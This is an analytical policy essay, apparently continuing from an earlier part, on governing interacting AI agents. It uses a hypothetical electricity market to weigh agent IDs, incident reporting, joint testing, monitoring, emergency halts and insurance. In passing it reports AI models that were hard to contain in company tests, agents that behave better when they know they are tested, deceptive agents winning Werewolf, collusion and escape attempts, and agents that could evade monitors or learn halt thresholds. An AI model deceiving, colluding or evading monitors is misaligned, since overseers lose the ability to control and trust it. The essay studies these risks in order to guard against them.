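His main example in that interview was COVID-19, which he said caused more than $10 trillion in damage. Experts had long known that such a pandemic was likely, and he argued that spending $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. Shulman believes trusted AI advisers would have changed the outcome. The advisers could have told both leaders and the public how a slow response would hurt those leaders, so a politician who ignored the advice would take the blame. The host, Rob Wiblin, raised the sceptics'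 objections that many people distrust sources with excellent records, and that politics is partly a contest for power. An opposition party, for example, might ask its AI adviser how to delay a vaccine until after an election.

COVID-19 is some evidence against Shulman's larger argument, because human advisers warned leaders and most governments still prepared badly. He could reply that AI advice would be better and more public, but this is a prediction. The pandemic also threatened most leaders' careers more than their lives, and many failures of interacting agents would be more like the pandemic in this respect than like nuclear war.

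Warnings about AI are at least reaching the companies. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Both companies described only what they might do, and neither statement commits a competitor to do the same.

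The number of decisive actors is still small, but it may soon grow. Perhaps a dozen developers make the most capable models, so governments know whom to negotiate with. But Britain's NCSC expects models that anyone can download to approach the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra during 2027. This is the exception Shulman allowed for, at least for cyberattacks. The superpowers could restrain their own companies and still face attackers outside the agreement.

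Time is harder to judge because it depends on when people notice the danger. Shulman said in the interview that having two years rather than two months to make advanced AI safe could make an enormous difference. He opposed an early voluntary pause, partly because it might use up the chance to pause later, when a pause would do more good and clear evidence would make governments more willing to act. That strategy depends on somebody recognising the right moment. Anthropic took 81 days to report the false murder tip, even though it held all the records. A government watching dozens of companies and several rival states would probably be slower.

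There is already some doubt about whether people can take back control. According to the same Axios report in November, both companies had internal models that were hard to contain or control in tests. Those models had not taken over an army or a power grid, and the companies could still decide not to release them. Taking back control would be harder once hospitals, banks and armed forces had rebuilt their work around AI, because switching it off, though possible in theory, would itself cause a disaster.

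### A warning about the shared electricity model

Suppose the model that fifteen of the electricity traders share comes to run power stations in thirty countries. Honest AI advisers tell each energy minister that each year there is a 2 percent chance of a fault that would shut down all the stations for months. That is about an 18 percent chance of a catastrophe over ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

The ministers could prepare by keeping enough trained staff to run the stations by hand. This would cost money every year and make a country's electricity more expensive than that of neighbours that didn't do it. The ministers would probably survive the collapse, so they would have less reason to act than leaders facing a nuclear war. But the problem is easier than climate change in one respect, because a country that trained its own staff would protect itself even if its neighbours did nothing, as long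 as its grid could run separately from theirs.

The optimistic case is therefore fairly strong for a danger that one government can see and reduce alone. It is weaker where safety depends on rivals all showing restraint, as in a military crisis, or where nobody can tell when control is lost. Even in the electricity example, the advisers could warn of the danger only if they knew that thirty countries relied on one model, and existing rules do not clearly make anyone responsible for collecting that information.

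## Choosing measures for the gaps that remain

Researchers have proposed several measures for failures that no existing institution can handle. One is a register of which companies run their agents on which models. It would show the thirty energy ministers that they all rely on the same model. Official bodies in the United States, Singapore and China already treat interactions between agents as a distinct risk, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so they have reason to consider these proposals.

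The broadest recent agenda came from a workshop in Paris held by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on how AI systems interact, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The resulting memo, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises, sets out five areas for action:

- **Identify.** Create standard IDs for agents and registries of models.
- **Evaluate.** Test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
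- **Monitor.** Watch continuously, and contain trouble automatically at the speed of AI.
- **Report.** Share incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise.** Use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward careful behaviour.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the harder question is who should carry out each of these measures, and the foundation made that the subject of a seminar in September 2026. In the electricity market, the operator could do much of the work, but it is often unclear who could do it across several industries or countries.

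### Tying each agent to someone responsible

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information about the instance, such as its past incidents or which agent created it. In one example, a user's agent creates several others to make scam calls through different providers. Each call record includes an ID that links back to the original agent, so the police can find the person behind all the calls. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also find this person without IDs, by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

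An ID is useful only if criminals cannot alter it, forge it or attach someone else's to their own agent. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent much of this, but they cannot ensure that the information in an ID is accurate. If a company forgets to update its agent's safety record, the agent's ID will be genuine but outdated.

IDs also threaten privacy, since anyone who collected them could follow a person's agent from one service to another. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design that reduces this risk. An agent's principal registers with a third-party registry, which issues a pseudonym that works like a car's number plate. Other parties see only the pseudonym, but they can ask the registry to trace it if the agent causes harm. Each agent also has a profile that lists its underlying model and what its principal has authorised it to do, and the agent can let others see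 parts of this profile. With access to these profiles, the electricity market operator could count how many traders use the same model.

Supporters often compare agent IDs to Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. Secure connections became normal without a central authority enforcing them, partly because browsers warned people about sites without them. Reid and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent issuer, and that no single party has the standing or the funding to build one.

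Issuing IDs for agents would be harder than the comparison with Let's Encrypt suggests. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds, and a fraudulent shop can pass. An issuer of agent IDs would have to establish that a real person or company accepts responsibility, which is slower and more expensive. Existing company records could help. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports a proposal from the foundation that oversees the codes identifying companies in financial markets to extend that system to agents.

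Cancelling an ID is also difficult. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) notes that certificates usually expire after days or months, while agents act in fractions of a second. If an electricity company withdrew its agent's authority but the certificate lasted another day, the agent could still take part in 288 five-minute rounds. A five-minute certificate would solve this, but then a ten-minute fault at the issuer would lock all twenty agents out of the market. One compromise is to let agents trade for an hour after their last successful check, which limits a rogue agent to twelve more rounds.

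Governments could make IDs much harder to avoid. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests requiring whoever deals with an agent to check its registration, as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Revoking the registration would then quickly destroy the agent's economic value. Revocation would do less to stop agents that trade with each other in cryptocurrency or with people who ignore the law.

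Partial systems for identifying AI agents already operate. Since January 2026, Mastercard's system in Australia has let shops and banks see when an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. In November, the Linux Foundation took on Agent Name Service, an open standard for verifying agents (3BL Media, *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service*, 2026). But *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) describes a "land grab" among competing protocols. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that internet engineers at a meeting in San Francisco were still discussing how to identify agents. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, which seems wise while the standards are unsettled.

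### Sharing reports of faults and near misses

Suppose the shared electricity model behaves strangely about once a year at each of the fifteen companies. Each company sees one puzzling event a year and moves on. If they all reported to one office, it would receive more than one report a month, all about the same model.

The market operator could require such reports from the traders, but extending the requirement to developers and other industries would probably take a law. Developers' existing duties begin only when the developer learns of serious harm, so they don't cover most near misses. The reports would take little work to write. The bigger concern is that a company that admits a fault may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it.

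Aviation's confidential reporting system is a partial model for AI agents. NASA has collected safety reports from American pilots and others since 1976, and the regulator usually waives penalties for accidental breaches that people report promptly. A similar scheme for agents should send reports to the operator instead of to competitors, who could use them to learn each other's pricing strategies.

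Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers publish quarterly "model deployment cards", which would report how a model behaves after release, including any attempts to collude or escape. They hope that once one developer does so, others will feel pressure to follow. These reports would help regulators notice trends, but they would be far too slow for a fault that spreads within hours.

### Testing all twenty agents together

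A joint test would show the companies how their agents behave together, which none of them can find out alone. The operator would simulate the market with realistic weather, demand and transmission lines, and each company would submit a sealed copy of its agent. The operator would then run the same evening many times, changing one condition at a time.

No test of two or three agents would reveal the six o'clock shortage, because it takes fifteen agents, each holding back 7 megawatts, to use up the region's 100 spare megawatts. A computer could test all 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three among the twenty agents, but there are 15,504 possible groups of fifteen, and only one consists of the fifteen agents that share a model.

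Testing all twenty at once and then looking for the cause is much quicker. If the region runs short, the operator can rerun the evening twenty times, each time replacing one agent with a simple program that sells all its power. Replacing any of the fifteen prevents the shortage, because the other fourteen hold back only 98 megawatts. Replacing any of the other five makes no difference. After 21 runs, the operator knows which agents to examine. If each agent held back 8 megawatts, no single replacement would prevent the shortage, and the operator would have to replace agents in groups.

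Detecting rare faults takes many more runs. If the shared model makes its mistake on 1 percent of evenings, a test of 100 evenings has a 37 percent chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 evenings, the chance falls to 5 percent. These figures assume that the simulated evenings resemble real ones, which is hard to check for conditions that have never occurred.

A good test result also goes out of date. If each company updates its agent once a month, the market changes about every day and a half. Even agents that have not been updated may behave differently as the others adapt. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes its tests against a handful of other booking agents, then six months later competes with dozens for the same slots. They recommend updating the test environment regularly and comparing each agent with its own earlier behaviour, which does not depend on the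 rest of the market.

Agents may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. To check for this, Reid and colleagues suggest repeating the same test with instructions that tell the agent it is being evaluated, that it is in real use, or that nobody is monitoring it. Even then, no number of passes proves that a failure is impossible.

Recent experiments give reason to include a hostile participant in tests. WOLF, a test that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2025, has agents play the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies. According to Reid and colleagues, agents playing the deceivers won 70 percent of games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent people. In a 2026 experiment, adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a debate cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Electricity agents that performed well among honest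 partners could therefore do badly if an attacker hijacked one of them. But neither experiment measures how often that would happen in a market, because the researchers told some agents to deceive.

Some behaviour takes months to appear. In AI Village, an environment that the organisation Sage has run for over a year, agents that were asked to interact with outside agents built a public contact page and registered themselves in online directories of agents. A test lasting one simulated evening would not show agents changing their surroundings in this way.

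There is not yet an established arena where rival companies can enter their own agents and share the results, and Reid and colleagues list this among the open problems. Building one would be expensive. The UK AI Security Institute took five months to build one simulated company network, and a whole market could take longer. The operator could split the cost among the twenty companies and make participation a condition of trading. It should keep the detailed results to itself, because knowing how rivals' agents respond to a price cut would be very useful to a company that wanted to collude.

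### Watching the whole population

Monitoring can catch changes after the tests. The operator already receives every offer, so it could look for prices that rise together or for many companies holding back power at once. It would need to allow for innocent causes, such as higher gas prices.

Speed is a problem even with perfect monitoring. If fifteen agents withdraw power in the same five-minute round, the operator sees the pattern only once the shortage has begun. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. Electricity companies could submit provisional offers half an hour early and explain any large change. In the earlier example, the operator's staff needed half an hour to understand what was happening, so that much notice would give them just enough time.

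Outside an organised market, nobody has such a complete view. Payment companies see purchases, developers see requests to their own models, and cloud providers see computing use. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) recommends learning from shipping, where vessels broadcast their identity, position and speed. The model is attractive, but crews trying to avoid sanctions sometimes turn off their transmitters, and agents could do the same.

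Tracking agents is also much more intrusive than tracking ships. A cargo ship's movements reveal little about anyone's private life, while a personal agent may hold information about its owner's illnesses, debts and politics. A government that could track every agent could monitor nearly everyone. Monitoring is therefore easiest to justify where agents control something essential and act for companies, as the electricity traders do. Even there, regulators can often use totals instead of individual records.

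### Stopping agents on several platforms at once

An operator can suspend its own market, as stock exchanges already do with circuit breakers. But a faulty update to a popular model might disrupt electricity, freight and banking in the same hour, and no single operator could stop all three. Reid and colleagues note that the technical pieces for doing so exist. For example, software registries already withdraw bad releases, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to attacks. But there is no organisation to bring the platforms together and no legal protection for whoever stops them.

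The lack of legal protection could seriously delay the response to an emergency, because a cautious lawyer would advise developers and platforms to wait. A developer that cut off its model might face claims from every customer that lost money, and competing platforms that jointly shut out a group of agents might face a complaint under competition law.

A legislature could remove this obstacle by naming an official who may order a halt for, say, two hours. The law would protect companies that obeyed, require a judge to approve any extension, and compensate people harmed by a mistaken halt. Each industry would also need a safe way to stop. Banks could hold new payments, but power stations should keep running. The official could not halt agents in another country, so governments would have to agree in advance to act together.

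False alarms would be the main ongoing drawback. An automatic check every five minutes runs 105,120 times a year, so even one false alarm in 10,000 checks would cause ten or eleven unnecessary halts a year. Requiring two separate warning signs, each with that same false alarm rate, would cut this to about one every 950 years if their errors were independent. The errors would seldom be independent, but the reduction could still be large.

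Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for some automatic halts secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them, but secret triggers are harder for courts and the public to check. A reasonable compromise is to publish who can order a halt and for how long, while showing the exact triggers only to an independent auditor.

### Insurance, liability and private regulators

Compulsory insurance could cover damage that companies could not pay for and also encourage them to take precautions. An insurer could charge less to an electricity company that switched to a model few others used. The discount would give the company a financial reason it otherwise lacks to care about the monoculture.

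Shared faults also make this insurance hard to sell. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of an accident every year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely get more than twenty. If all the companies rely on one faulty model, the insurer may get no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average number of claims is the same, but the insurer needs enough money to pay for the worst year. Many insurers would exclude the risk instead.

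The American nuclear industry has one way around this problem. Plant operators must buy insurance and also contribute to a common fund after a serious accident at any plant, which gives each of them a reason to worry about the others' safety. Twenty electricity companies could run a similar fund, though it would be useless after a catastrophe that destroyed the economy its money came from.

Some governments may weaken liability. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a type of company that people would own but only AI agents would operate, and that Delaware has a similar proposal. Such companies could give customers someone to sue, but they could also let owners shift their liabilities to a company with no money. Lawmakers should therefore require these companies to have adequate assets or insurance, as Hadfield suggests for any agent with legal personhood.

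Hadfield also proposes competing private regulators, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to work out how to meet it. Each AI company would have to hire one and follow its rules. A regulator whose customers missed the target could lose its licence. The closest precedent is FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, though FINRA has no competitors.

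Private regulators could pay for experts and research that governments struggle to afford, but companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator caught being too lenient would lose all its business, and that public regulators are vulnerable to industry pressure too. This reply works for car accidents, which happen often enough to measure, but is much less convincing for a catastrophe that might occur once in a century, because a careless regulator could keep a perfect record for decades.

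Competition between regulators creates another difficulty when agents interact. If four private regulators each supervised five of the electricity companies, none of them would see that fifteen shared a model. The government would have to make them pool that information or monitor the whole market itself.

### Preparing to absorb the harm

All these measures can fail, so it makes sense to also prepare to limit the damage if they do. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish changing AI itself from changing the society around it. They argue that controlling developers will get harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

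Society can adapt to harmful uses of AI at three stages. It can make them harder or more costly, block the initial harm when someone tries anyway, or limit the damage that follows. For attacks on essential infrastructure, examples include better detection of intruders, AI tools for defenders, and backup equipment with plans for rapid repair.

The region was only 5 megawatts short at six o'clock, so a factory that had agreed in advance to cut its use by 10 megawatts on request would have prevented the shortage. This would have worked whether the cause was a bad forecast, collusion or an attack, and without anyone having to identify an agent.

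The hijacking during the cold spell is much harder to absorb because it left the region 805 megawatts short. The most valuable preparation for it is a standing order to keep generating power. Batteries for home ventilators and generators for hospitals would save lives in either case.

Spare equipment costs money while it sits idle, and companies may take more risks if they know that someone else will limit the damage. Adaptation also helps little once people have permanently lost control, though it can help before then, because people who still know how to run a power station can refuse to leave it to a machine.

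### What the measures could make worse

The costs would weigh most heavily on small companies. If registration, testing and reporting cost each company $200,000 a year, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue and 0.004 percent for one with $5 billion. Rules meant to control powerful agents could therefore leave more of the market to the largest companies. Chan and colleagues add that people who run their own agents might lose access to services or have to rent an agent from a big provider. A free public issuer of IDs and simpler tests for small companies would reduce these problems.

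The new systems would also be tempting targets. A register of which companies use which model would show an attacker where one flaw could do the most damage. Someone who gained the power to halt agents could cause the shutdown that power was meant to prevent. Separate registers for each industry would limit the damage from a single theft but make it harder to notice that several industries depend on the same model. A small, well-protected office could hold the combined list, and any halt that covers more than one industry could require approval from two people from different organisations.

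### Which measures to adopt first

The best measures to start with are cheap, use powers somebody already has, and help even if the diagnosis is wrong. The region should therefore adopt measures in roughly this order.

| Measure | Gap it fills | Who could introduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A confidential register of each agent's owner, model and forecast supplier | Nobody knows that fifteen traders share a model | Market operator |
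| Standing orders to keep generating, paid cuts in demand, and regular practice at manual trading | There may be no time to find the cause, and staff may lose their skills | Market operator |
| Joint tests of all twenty agents, with monitoring between tests | No company can see the combined effect, including learned collusion | Market operator |
| Shared incident reports | The operator and the developer each see half of a failure | Energy regulator, then a national law |
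| Legal power to halt agents across industries | One fault may strike several markets at once | Legislature |
| Compulsory insurance and a common fund | Companies can cause more damage than they can pay for | Legislature |

The register comes first because it needs only a short form and makes the tests and reports more informative. The operator doesn't have to wait for a global standard on agent IDs, since it already knows all twenty companies. Universal IDs matter more in open environments such as Moltbook, where nobody can list the principals. Private regulators can wait until someone has shown how to measure how well they prevent rare disasters.

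The power to halt agents across industries ranks lower only because it will take longest to establish. Legislators should start drafting the law now, since it addresses the gap most likely to turn a regional accident into a catastrophe. They could begin by asking the operators of water, freight, banking and hospital systems to keep the same kind of register. If one model appeared in all the registers, the government would know which industries to bring together for the first rehearsal.
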